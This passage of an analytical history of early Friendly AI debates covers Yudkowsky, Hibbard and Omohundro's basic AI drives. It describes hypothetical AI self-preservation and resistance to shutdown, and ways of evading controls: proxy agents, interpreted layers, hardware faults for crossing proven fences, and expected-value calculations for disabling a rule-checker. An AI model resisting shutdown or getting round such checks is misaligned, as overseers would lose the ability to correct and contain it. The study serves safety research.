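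Programmers can't always state their reasons, so an anchor marks a judgement whose causes nobody fully knows and prompts the AI to look for them in what was going on in the programmer's mind. Anchors can help a prohibition survive when its official justification turns out to be false. Suppose the designers tell the parcel robot to stay out of private gardens because wet grass damages its wheels, and the robot discovers that the grass is harmless. It would drop the prohibition without an anchor, but an anchor would lead it to consider that the designers may have had a further reason, and it might discover that people value their privacy.

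Yudkowsky warns against using anchors to lock values in place. An anchor gives the AI evidence that a reason exists, but making the anchor stronger doesn't supply the reason. A nervous programmer might attach an anchor of maximum strength to "Don't kill humans", and he thinks the AI would correctly infer that the strength came from the programmer's nervousness. If the AI had independent grounds for thinking the nervousness mistaken, every anchor that resulted from it would lose its force at once.

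### Errors in the AI's own design

The mistake may lie in the goal system itself. Causal validity semantics has the AI treat its entire goal system, including the code, as the result of a chain of causes leading back to its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky compares such a mistake to typing "friendly" and seeing "frqendly" on the screen. The typist doesn't adopt the new spelling, because the q didn't come from the plan to write the word. A programmer's bug or radiation that flips one bit of memory is the same kind of extraneous cause.

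The safer parcel robot's utility function subtracts 1,000 parcels for each injury. If radiation changed the minus sign to a plus, a robot that judges everything by its present utility function would want to injure people and would protect the altered sign. A robot with causal validity semantics would trace the plus sign to its cause, find that no designer chose it, and restore the minus sign. Yudkowsky says that an accident to the goal system can cause a catastrophe in such an AI only if the AI also accepts the accident as a valid source of goals.

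This protection works only if the fault leaves intact whatever does the checking. Yudkowsky expects the AI's deepest principles to support one another, so that if one is damaged, the others can detect it. He concedes that if the whole Friendly philosophy disappeared, the AI could not regrow it from only a record of what the programmers had said and written. In that case, he hopes the AI would lose all its preferences and go through an orderly shutdown that the programmers had arranged in advance.

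Yudkowsky calls the underlying principle the rule of derivative validity, which holds that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." It is meant for emergencies, such as the AI catching its programmers in a deliberate lie about something basic. The AI could then no longer rely on their assurances that they can be trusted, and it might decide to reject human values altogether. But its own goals came from humans, so under the rule it would have to reject those as well.

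Yudkowsky admits that the rule has a serious difficulty. Humans came from evolution, and evolution came from chemicals that valued nothing. If effects can never be more valid than their causes, no human value is valid, and neither is the AI's reason for applying the rule. His proposed solution is "renormalization", in which the goal system as a whole judges each of its parts, including this rule. He calls the resulting theory "still very tentative". On this theory, an AI with mostly sound goals could repair the rest, though one with mostly bad goals might use the same process to remove the sound ones.

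In his 2003 critique of the Institute's guidelines, Hibbard objected to the definition of Friendliness that these ideas produce. Under that definition, the AI should base its values on what human minds have in common and leave out the peculiarities of individual programmers. Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligence could know people well enough to do this, so the programmers would have to choose the AI's values until then. Yudkowsky did intend the programmers to supply provisional values, so he was relying on the AI to find the errors in them before those errors did any damage.

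Yudkowsky later gave up these designs. In June 2006 he told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* he would still call correct, except perhaps a passage on the value of information, which was standard theory anyway. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held.

### 2004: keeping a target and choosing it

The emphasis had already changed two years earlier. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) divides the work of building Friendly AI into three problems. One is to maintain a "well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". The invariant is the target that stays the same in every version of the AI, however much its code changes. The other two problems are to choose something good for the AI to do and to design a framework for the invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

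Yudkowsky considered maintaining the invariant the easiest of the three problems in theory, and designing a safe framework the hardest. Someone who thought that no value could survive in a self-modifying AI would have expected the opposite order, but Yudkowsky now worried mainly that the wrong value would survive.

If programmers train an AI to make people smile, it may acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces can satisfy, and cover the solar system with them. If the target is a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them, the AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing its total reward. Either AI could keep its original goal through a million rewrites without escaping from any rule, and the damage would come from its keeping that goal.

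Yudkowsky distinguishes this failure from failing to keep any target at all. He lists self-modification that works by chance and preserves nothing in particular, as in directed evolution, among the easier ways to wipe out the human species. Suppose a company makes 1,000 slightly different copies of the safer parcel robot each month and keeps the ten that deliver the most parcels. The company will tend to keep copies that have lost the penalty for injuries, even though the original robot would never have agreed to delete it. Goal preservation protects a value only when the AI decides what its successors will be like and can predict the results.

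Yudkowsky proposed setting the target by having the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. But he complained that people found the choice of target too much fun to argue about. Without a technical solution, he wrote, the intentions of a superintelligence's designer would have no effect on the outcome.

In 2001, Yudkowsky described an AI that could tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error". By 2004, he thought that giving an AI a slightly wrong target could be enough to kill everyone. He still wanted the AI to be able to revise or replace its method of working out what people wanted, but the programmers would have to specify precisely what every revision had to preserve.

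### The giant cheesecake and the murder pill

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic were editing (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). He called one of them the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. Oxford University Press published that chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

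In this chapter, Yudkowsky addresses a claim he says he often hears, that Friendly AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI will be able to change its source code and break any constraints placed on it. This is a crude form of the self-modification objection, aimed at the Institute's own project.

Yudkowsky replies that the argument commits the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. The name comes from an imaginary futurist who reasons that more intelligent minds can bake larger cheesecakes, that superintelligences could therefore bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The futurist never asks whether a superintelligence would want to bake one. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* quotes the chapter's definition of the mistake as a leap "directly from capability to actuality" without considering motive. Yudkowsky finds the same leap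 in the claim that an AI would wipe out humanity simply because it could.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with free access to its source code could change its goals, but wouldn't necessarily have a motive to. He gives a human example of goal preservation, saying that he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die.

The chapter's opening pages contain a less familiar version of the argument. Old science fiction magazine covers showed insect-like aliens carrying off human women. Yudkowsky (2006) imagines an illustrator defending such a cover by saying that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to prefer soft skin to hard exoskeletons. Perhaps they could, Yudkowsky answers, "but would they want to?" An alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to acquire a taste that would draw it away from them. The illustrator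 has assumed that any sensible creature would end up with human tastes.

The murder pill example refutes the argument that an AI can't keep its values if it is able to change them, but it doesn't show that rules outside those values will last. The first parcel robot, which cares only about deliveries, has a motive to switch off its checker, so the prediction that it will do so doesn't rest on ability alone. Yudkowsky's insistence on looking for a motive makes the argument against external constraints more precise.

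Yudkowsky's critics spoke of "constraints", but his reply is about changing an AI's goals. This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to add an ethical module to an AI with other goals, but hardly at all for the Institute's own designs, which put the AI's values in its goals.

Even an AI that wouldn't knowingly change its values might damage them by mistake while trying to improve its code. Yudkowsky responds to this concern by pointing to how engineers check computer chips. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and the maker can't repair it after sale, so engineers guide a computer through a formal proof that the design is correct. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. He adds that the automatic methods of the time couldn't design and verify a whole chip on their own.

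In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from the Institute, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain why the standard has to be so high. An AI whose plan fails in the outside world can update its beliefs and try again, but when it rewrites itself, it may have to make a million changes in a row without a single catastrophic one. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving all of them. If the risk per change were one in a billion, their chance of surviving would be 99.9%. They suggest that very strong guarantees about an AI's motivations may be possible because computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic, even though nobody could prove how its plans would turn out in the world.

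A proof of this kind could show that the new version of an AI has the same goals as the old one, but not that these are the goals its designers meant to give it. Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued at length about this second problem.

### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Hibbard agreed that rules were the wrong approach. His article *Super-Intelligent Machines* appeared in the journal *Computer Graphics* in 2001, and Yudkowsky later quoted its central paragraph in full in an email. Hibbard wanted to replace laws for machines with emotions, above all "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, using a form of reinforcement learning in which human happiness rewarded the machines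 and unhappiness punished them.

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that drugging people into euphoria would satisfy these values, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The system would appear to work until it could replace people with mannequins and no longer expected to lose the resulting fight. Hibbard replied that this described a crude reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would build a model of the world in which human happiness meant things like family life, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that babies begin by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and that these simple values grow into a rich love for their mothers. He responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

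The example shows that simple rewards can grow into richer values in people. Whether the same would happen in a machine depends on what turns a baby's first rewards into love. Hibbard thought that any true intelligence would have this feature. If it depends instead on how human brains develop, a machine with another design could fully understand love and still care only about the original reward signal.

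The argument resumed in June 2006 because Yudkowsky's draft chapter used Hibbard's 2001 article as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether the AI described in the article would end up tiling the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also told a story, which he noted might be apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank photographs had been taken in cloudy weather.

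Hibbard answered the next day that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network and that he had changed his design in 2004. He also argued that any machine worthy of the name superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradictory assumptions, since the imagined AI was clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

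Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as somebody wants. Even an ordinary program can tell a smiley face from a human smile, because the pictures have different pixels. As an example, he described an AI trained on three pictures of smiles, labelled as good, and twelve of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad. After growing into a superintelligence, it encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. "Human smiles are good" and "anything smile-shaped is good" both fit the training pictures, but they classify the smiley faces differently, and nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the programmers intended.

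Greater intelligence doesn't correct a wrong classification, because the AI uses its intelligence to pursue whichever classification it already has. Yudkowsky wrote that a network of galactic size would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He also wrote that "the AI *is* the code", so it doesn't inspect its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing, as people imagine. Training wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake either. A young AI can't cover the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that smiley faces don't count. By the time it can, the smiley faces will far outnumber people's frowns, too many for the frowns to correct it.

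Hibbard's strongest reply was that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. People rely on one another to classify things in much the same way, and almost all agree that a tiny smiley face isn't a human being. In his 2004 design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward. Another would learn how to act, with the happiness measured by the first set as its reward.

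This removes the fixed recogniser that the smiley faces exploited, but Yudkowsky thought the machine could get the agreement it wanted in a similar way, from tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" His own external reference semantics had also let people keep correcting the machine's idea of what is good, but he had treated their agreement as evidence about something else, while Hibbard made it the reward. Faking agreement hurts a machine that wants evidence, but can benefit one that wants the agreement itself, unless its idea of agreement already excludes fakes.

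Hibbard asked Yudkowsky either to show that reinforcement learning fails in general or to attack a stronger version of it, and listed six features that version should have. For example, the machine would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would also average people's happiness, so that it gained nothing by increasing their number. Yudkowsky compared the list to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", because none of the features addressed how the machine would come to classify people and happiness correctly.

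Yudkowsky had said that he didn't think reinforcement learning was enough to produce intelligence. Hibbard reasonably answered that, if so, a machine based on it would pose no threat, and Yudkowsky should argue that point instead of supposing that the machine had taken over the galaxy. But the smiley-face argument assumes only a machine that is good at achieving its goals and learned its idea of happiness from too few examples, so it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's doubts about reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, where he quoted Hibbard's charge that he preferred "drama over reason".

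They also disagreed about whether such a machine would correct its own values. Hibbard suggested that even a machine hard-wired to recognise humans might notice that people would be happier if they could take on other physical forms, and then modify itself so that it still recognised them as human. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was predicting the machine's behaviour by imagining himself in its place. By the reasoning of the murder pill, the machine would make the change only if its present recogniser scored the result higher. If that recogniser responds only to human faces, people without faces add nothing to the score, and the machine has a reason to stop them from changing.

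Hibbard believed that no proof of perpetual friendliness was possible, and that about the most anyone could do was make an AI "more likely" to be friendly. He thought that effective learning depended on things like mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas", which seemed to him hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wish to prove that an AI would never violate certain invariants.

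## 2007 and 2008: Omohundro's drives, and why barriers become problems to solve

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about particular designs. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to work out what almost any sufficiently advanced AI would do, regardless of its design. He concluded that if changing itself would serve a machine's goals, the machine will work against whatever prevents the change. *Creating Friendly AI* had mostly left out this incentive.

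Omohundro was president of a company called Self-Aware Systems, according to MIRI's *Steve Omohundro* page. He was not on the Singularity Institute's staff, but he worked closely with it. According to his *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), he sat on the Institute's Advisory Board and spoke at its San Francisco conference that September, which about 1,000 people attended. The Institute also interviewed him in October, as he noted in *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009).

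His conference talk drew on *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), a long paper about whether a system will still behave as its designers intended after many generations of self-improvement. He posted a more direct version, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), in November, and it was published the following February in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that isn't limited to one kind of task. By "drives" he means tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. An agent can act against a drive, as Omohundro explained in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), but it loses something by doing so and needs some explicit benefit in return.

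Omohundro wanted machines to rewrite their own code. In a lecture that October, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he listed disasters caused by programming errors, including a $500 million rocket that blew up 40 seconds after takeoff and a fault in radiation software that killed eight patients. He estimated that a programmer on a large project produces about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that people shouldn't write software, especially where safety depends on it. He proposed instead a system that would have a formal model of its own program and hardware, reason about possible changes, and be able to alter every part of itself. Nobody had built one yet, but he knew of at least five groups that were trying.

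### From a goal to a utility function

Omohundro presented the drives in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), begins with a system that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. His argument applied whatever the goal was, and whether the builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His example was a robot that plays chess. Ron Arkin, speaking about the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines, and Omohundro replied that chess machines could be dangerous too.

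A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. Such a change affects everything the system does afterwards, so even a small improvement can be worth a lot. Suppose the parcel robot could spend a week rewriting its route-finding program and then deliver 84 parcels a day instead of 80. It would deliver 560 fewer parcels that week, but nearly 14,600 more over the next ten years. But an edit that subtly altered its goals would last just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything.

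This step assumes that a machine treats editing its program as one more action to evaluate. In the Stanford lecture, Omohundro called such choices economic decisions. A system has to divide its resources between doing its task and thinking about how to do it better. He said this doesn't lead to an infinite regress of thinking about how much to think, because at some point acting has a higher expected value than further thought.

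The system also has to find out what its goals are, because its original builders may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. The parcel robot's code might favour quiet streets, for example, even though this preference isn't written explicitly anywhere in it. A later version could lose the preference while rewriting the code for speed. A system that expects its successors to modify themselves will therefore want to state its present goals clearly, so that later changes serve them. If it has several goals, it also has to decide how much each is worth. Omohundro's example is a robot that plays both chess and checkers and needs some way of choosing between them.

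It matters how a robot with a separate rule-checker draws up this statement of its goals. The robot as a whole behaves as if it cared about both parcels and keeping away from pedestrians. If it inferred its goals from that behaviour, it might write down both. If only the planner's goal counts, the checker is just another fact about the robot's circumstances. The self-modification objection assumes that only the planner's goal counts, but Omohundro's reasoning doesn't show that every machine would see its goals that way.

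He then argued that the clarified goals will take the form of a utility function, because a system without one can waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and then want to set off again. If each trip costs $100, they lose $300 on every circuit and gain nothing. Omohundro calls this kind of flaw a vulnerability, meaning that it uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own values.

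Inconsistent beliefs can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets takes in $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Omohundro calls these "Dutch bets"; economists also speak of a Dutch book.

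The expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and later economists extended, connects these cases to utility functions. In Omohundro's version, an agent that has none of these vulnerabilities must behave as if it had a utility function and probabilities, chose the action with the highest expected utility, and updated the probabilities on new evidence by Bayes' rule. The original proofs began with axioms of rationality, and he saw no reason why an AI that had developed in some complicated way should obey them. He restated the proofs in terms of wasted resources because such an AI would have a reason to stop losing money.

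In San Francisco, Omohundro illustrated the difference between evolution and self-improvement with a bird that attacked its reflection in the bumper of his car. It flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it corrects only mistakes that have already done harm. A self-improving system can look for mistakes it hasn't made yet. Omohundro expected such systems to become far more rational than people, whatever design they started from.

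The theorem is too weak to support this prediction. It describes a pattern of choices, which an agent can show without storing a utility function. Repairing an inconsistency may also take more resources than it saves, an exception Omohundro allowed for. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't restrict what an agent values. A robot that values keeping a metre away from pedestrians for its own sake can be as consistent as one that values only parcels. To be consistent, either robot would have to settle how much the distance is worth in parcels, but neither would have to drop the rule.

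### Protecting the function

If a system has an explicit utility function, a change to that function alters everything it does from then on. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through either a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The agent would then work against its original goal. He argued for goal preservation with a near-tautology, saying that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise it and "not some other utility".

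Omohundro expected systems to protect their utility functions by copying them and locking the copies in safe places. A system may also copy itself so that losing any one copy matters less. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the original will usually still try to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's.

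Yudkowsky had already described goal preservation in 2001, but as something that designers of a Friendly AI should plan for and use. Omohundro derived it from pressures that he thought would act on nearly any design, including one whose makers had never thought about stable goals. A careless project might therefore produce a machine with muddled goals that makes them consistent in a way nobody intended and then resists changes to them. Omohundro had no working system or experiment to confirm this, and formal tests of the premises came years later.

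The same reasoning gives the chess robot a motive to protect itself. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so it ranks that outcome very low and will try to prevent it, even if its designers never programmed a fear of death. The threat of being switched off is one of the main ways to enforce ethical rules, and a capable robot would treat the switch as another obstacle.

Omohundro also discussed wireheading. The chess robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro said the problem doesn't arise if the function refers to games won in the world. The robot then has a reason to keep the register accurate. Designers would still have to describe a won game accurately, the same difficulty Yudkowsky raised against Hibbard with the example of smiley faces.

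### When a system would change its own goals

In the Memphis talk, Omohundro named three circumstances in which a system would change its utility function. All three arise because the function exists physically, so storing it or showing it to others has effects of its own.

One case in which a system would change its own utility function is when that function refers to itself. Suppose a system's utility is the total time during which its stored utility function is set to zero. The system does best by overwriting that function with zero. Omohundro thought this design was obscure and that nobody was likely to want it.

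A system short of storage might also change its utility function. If the function takes up a significant share of memory, the system may delete parts it doesn't expect to use. The parcel robot might discard its instructions for delivering by boat if it worked in a desert town. Omohundro considered this unlikely as well, but it would be a problem for safety, because the system has most reason to delete the parts that deal with rare emergencies.

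He found the remaining case, which concerns threats, more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman, whose comments had led him to expand the paper. Suppose a thief regularly takes ten parcels a day from the parcel robot, so that it delivers 70 instead of 80. Chasing the thief would mean a further 30 fewer deliveries, so a robot that values only deliveries never gives chase, and the thief knows it. The robot could add a term to its utility function that values punishing thieves at 50 parcels, and let the thief read the new code. The threat would then be credible because the robot would carry it out.

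If the thief stays away, the robot delivers 80 parcels, so the edit is an improvement by the original count. On a day with a theft and a chase, the robot delivers only 40, but the edit is still an improvement if the thief strikes on fewer than one day in four, because the average stays above 70. The robot would then protect its goal of revenge along with its other goals, even on days when revenge gains it nothing.

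This exception shows that goal preservation is a prediction about what usually serves an agent's present goals. When others respond to what an agent wants, changing what it wants can serve those goals better. People who can switch a robot off might be in the same position as the thief. The robot could in principle make itself care about them so that they let it keep working, much as Yudkowsky's imagined AI might give up its goal of growth to avoid destruction. This works only if people can check that the change is real, and a robot that could fake the evidence would not need to change.

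### Two ways to prevent self-improvement

Omohundro expected somebody in the audience to suggest that designers simply stop these systems from improving themselves, perhaps by using operating-system barriers to keep the program from accessing its own machine code. He answered that an intelligent machine whose goals would benefit from a modification "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". It might find a fault in the operating system or persuade an administrator to change its permissions.

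Designers might also alter the system's goals so that it feels a kind of revulsion at changing itself. In Omohundro's description, editing its own source code would make the system feel nauseous. The aversion would be part of the machine's own goals rather than an external constraint, and the machine would have no reason to delete it. But it could still get the benefits of self-improvement without editing its own code.

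One way is to build a proxy agent, a separate machine or program that performs the modified computations. The parcel robot would leave its own route-finder alone, write a better one, run it on another computer, and follow the directions it receives. It would then deliver parcels as efficiently as if it had modified itself.

The other way is to add an interpreted layer. An interpreter is a program that reads instructions as data and carries them out, as a web browser does with the scripts on a page. The robot's basic code could consist only of a command to follow the instructions in a certain file. The robot could then change its behaviour completely by editing the file, while its basic code stayed the same. An aversion that covers only the source code doesn't apply to the file.

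The access barrier and the revulsion fail for different reasons. Nothing in the machine's goals supports the access barrier, so the machine has a motive to defeat it. The machine keeps the revulsion, but the revulsion covers less than the designers intended. They could extend it to proxy agents and instruction files, but a broad enough aversion might also stop the machine from learning anything new, since learning changes what a program will do. Omohundro compared closing these gaps one at a time to whacking moles. He called the attempt hopeless and said it would be better to accept self-improvement and make sure self-improving systems behave well.

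Both measures are meant to prevent self-improvement. Neither is an ethical rule, and Omohundro did not mention ethical modules in this part of the talk. The argument extends naturally to ethical rules, because a machine with a reason to get round one obstacle has the same kind of reason to get round another, but it applies only when the rule hinders the machine's goals. A ban on self-improvement hinders nearly every machine, because a better mind helps with nearly every goal, but a rule against injuring pedestrians matters only when injuring them, or risking it, would help the machine.

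Omohundro also overstated how hard a machine would try when he said it would devote all of its efforts to working around a barrier. Under the resource balance principle in his own account of efficiency, a rational system divides its resources so that a little more given to any one use would bring the same gain. It would therefore work on a barrier only while doing so brought a greater gain than using those resources elsewhere. A barrier that takes a lot of resources to defeat and blocks only a small gain could last indefinitely.

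Stopping self-improvement would also require the builders to cooperate, and Omohundro left Memphis doubting that they would. Another speaker there, Hugo de Garis, asked the audience whether they would still go ahead at full speed if artificial general intelligence was highly likely to cause human extinction, and half raised their hands. *Creating a Cooperative Future* reproduces a talk from later that month in which Omohundro told the World Transhumanist Association that this had shocked him.

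### Working out whether to remove a checker

The size of the gain and the chance of success both affect whether a machine will try to overcome a barrier. Suppose a robot scores 100 by its utility function if it keeps its rule-checker. If it tries to remove the checker and succeeds, it scores 160. If it fails, its owners restrict what it can do, and it scores 40. The robot estimates its chance of success at 0.8, so the expected value of trying is (0.8 × 160) + (0.2 × 40) = 136. This is more than 100, so the robot tries.

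If the chance of success is p, trying is worth 160p + 40(1 − p), which equals 100 when p is 0.5. A robot that expects to succeed less than half the time therefore leaves the checker alone, even though it places no value on the checker. If better security lowered the chance to 0.4, for instance, trying would be worth only 88.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this kind of comparison to conflict between AIs and humanity. Shulman argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might be able to overpower people but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed, so it has less motive to try. Its choice depends on how the value it expects from cooperating compares with the value of winning a conflict and the value of losing one. If nobody can build a robustly safe AI, Shulman suggests building systems whose demands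 for resources people can easily satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap in value between cooperating and winning.

The table shows how well such measures work by comparing the value of trying for the present robot with the value for a more capable one that expects to succeed 99% of the time.

| What the owners change | Value of keeping the checker | Value of trying, 80% chance of success | Value of trying, 99% chance of success |
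|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 136 | 158.8 |
| They scrap the robot if it fails, for a score of 0 | 100 | 128 | 158.4 |
| They reward it for keeping the checker | 140 | 136 | 158.8 |
| They give it goals that can't score above 110 | 100 | 96 | 109.3 |
| They make rule-breaking cost 200 in its utility function | 100 | −24 | −39.2 |

Scrapping the robot after a failed attempt makes little difference, since it doesn't expect to fail. Rewarding cooperation and capping the score both work on the present robot but fail on the more capable one. A cap of 100 would work on both, because the robot would already have everything it could want while the checker was running. A designer who could arrange that wouldn't need the robot to care about the rule, though it might be hard to find useful work that leaves a machine with nothing more to gain.

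In the last row, the utility function itself includes a loss of 200 for breaking the rule. If the attempt succeeds, the robot breaks the rule and scores 160 − 200 = −40. If it fails, the robot still scores 40. The expected value is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 40 = −24, so the robot leaves the checker in place. More ability makes the attempt look worse, because the robot is more likely to cause a result it considers bad. With these figures, any penalty above 60 would keep the robot from trying, even if it were certain to succeed.

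The robot might consider deleting the penalty before making an attempt on the checker. Suppose this edit would take no effort and be sure to succeed. The edited robot would again value an attempt at 136, so it would make one. But the present robot decides whether to make the edit, and its present function values that future at −24. The same function values leaving the penalty alone at 100, so the robot rejects the edit.

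This result depends on what the function penalizes. If it subtracts 200 only when this robot breaks the rule, the robot can build a second one to break the rule for it. Suppose that plan is worth 150 after accounting for construction. The first robot would choose it, keep its own checker running, and never incur the penalty. The rule would remain among its goals but protect no one, for the same reason that a revulsion at editing one's own code doesn't prevent the use of proxies.

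### Fences and systems that want to obey

Omohundro took up this difficulty in a 2012 chapter that applied the argument directly to safety constraints. His chess robot has learned that money buys chess books, tutoring and computing time, and that people withdraw money from cash machines. Nothing in its goals counts against robbing them. The designers therefore add a term to its utility function that gives a low value to being within ten feet of a cash machine. Omohundro again describes this as a kind of revulsion. The robot keeps its distance as long as the loss in utility is greater than the gain from a robbery.

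The robot still wants the money, so it might stand ten feet away and rob people there. If the designers added that stealing money is wrong, it might steal something else or get money in a way that doesn't count as stealing. If they added that taking things by force is wrong, it might hire people to do it. The robot could do all this without removing any of the rules, and goal preservation would even lead it to protect the ten-foot rule while it robbed people from just outside the limit. Putting a rule into the utility function therefore keeps the robot from removing it, but the robot will still look for whatever the rule doesn't cover.

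Omohundro's company was also working on mathematical models of the hardware and software that intelligent systems run on. With such a model, engineers can prove that a system won't violate a constraint, such as running only on certain machines. The guarantee has to be probabilistic, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory, but the engineers can calculate an upper limit on the risk. In his account, the most direct use of such a proof is to confine the system.

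A fence has the same weakness as the operating-system barrier if crossing it would serve the system's goals. The proof describes a model of the hardware, and such a system could look for ways the real machine differs from that model. On some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. The system could use this fault to change data it had no permission to touch, even though a proof that assumed ideal memory would still be mathematically correct.

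Omohundro therefore thought it "much better to create systems that want to obey". But this makes guarantees harder to prove. Engineers can check that a fence blocks a listed set of actions, but a system that wants to respect a constraint may not be clever enough to find the actions that do respect it. The parcel robot might want to avoid pedestrians and still misjudge how quickly a child can run into the road. A simple physical limit on the robot's speed might prevent the resulting accident.

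His answer was a hybrid system that searches freely for actions that score well by its utility function, but also has a small set of built-in actions that engineers have proved safe in advance. It falls back on these when anything isn't as expected, and the most general one is to turn itself off. A parcel robot built this way could invent new routes and loading methods, but if its sensors disagreed about what was in front of it, it would stop without first having to work out what to do.

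The hybrid needs the robot's values and its fallback to agree, because the drives give a machine reason to avoid being switched off. If the robot counts only parcels, the fallback is another external constraint, and the planner gains by disabling it. Counting each injury as a loss of 1,000 parcels removes most of this incentive but not all of it. Suppose the robot could deliver 80 more parcels by carrying on, with a 10% chance of an injury. Carrying on is then worth 80 − 100 = −20, and the robot would rather stop. At a 5% chance, carrying on is worth 80 − 50 = 30, which the robot would lose if a stricter fallback stopped it. The robot would accept the stricter fallback if it also gave enough weight to the possibility that its estimate of the risk was wrong, as an AI following Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions does.

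In 2008 Omohundro dismissed attempts to stop powerful systems from improving themselves. By 2012 he wanted to begin with systems that engineers deliberately limited, for example to particular hardware, a fixed period and a fixed amount of energy. He called the plan Safe-AI Scaffolding, after the temporary frames that hold up a stone building until the stones support one another. The limited systems would help people design more secure computers and work out which human values to build into more powerful machines. He accepted that people would eventually be unable to control those machines directly. At that stage he still wanted uncooperative systems to be restrained by precise laws, enforced by other intelligent systems.

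## 2009 to 2011: machine ethicists and the Singularity Institute read each other

Omohundro's argument is about machines that plan well and can rewrite themselves, and machine ethicists had built none by 2009. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, an article in Philosophy Now, described their work so far as mostly philosophical reflection, with "a few experiments" in programming parts of moral decision-making. These experiments and proposals put the ethics in different parts of the machine, so the self-modification objection applies much better to some than to others.

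### Where the ethics sits

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, who had organised the 2005 symposium, wrote MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a weightier one overrides it. The program scores each of the two actions on three such duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

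Ross gave no formula for weighing duties against each other, so the program learned a principle from a handful of cases that ethicists had judged. Under this principle, a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or fail badly to do good. When a patient refuses an antibiotic that would save her life, for example, the program advises the health worker to accept her decision if she refuses because of religious beliefs she has held for decades, but to try again if she has misunderstood the side effects.

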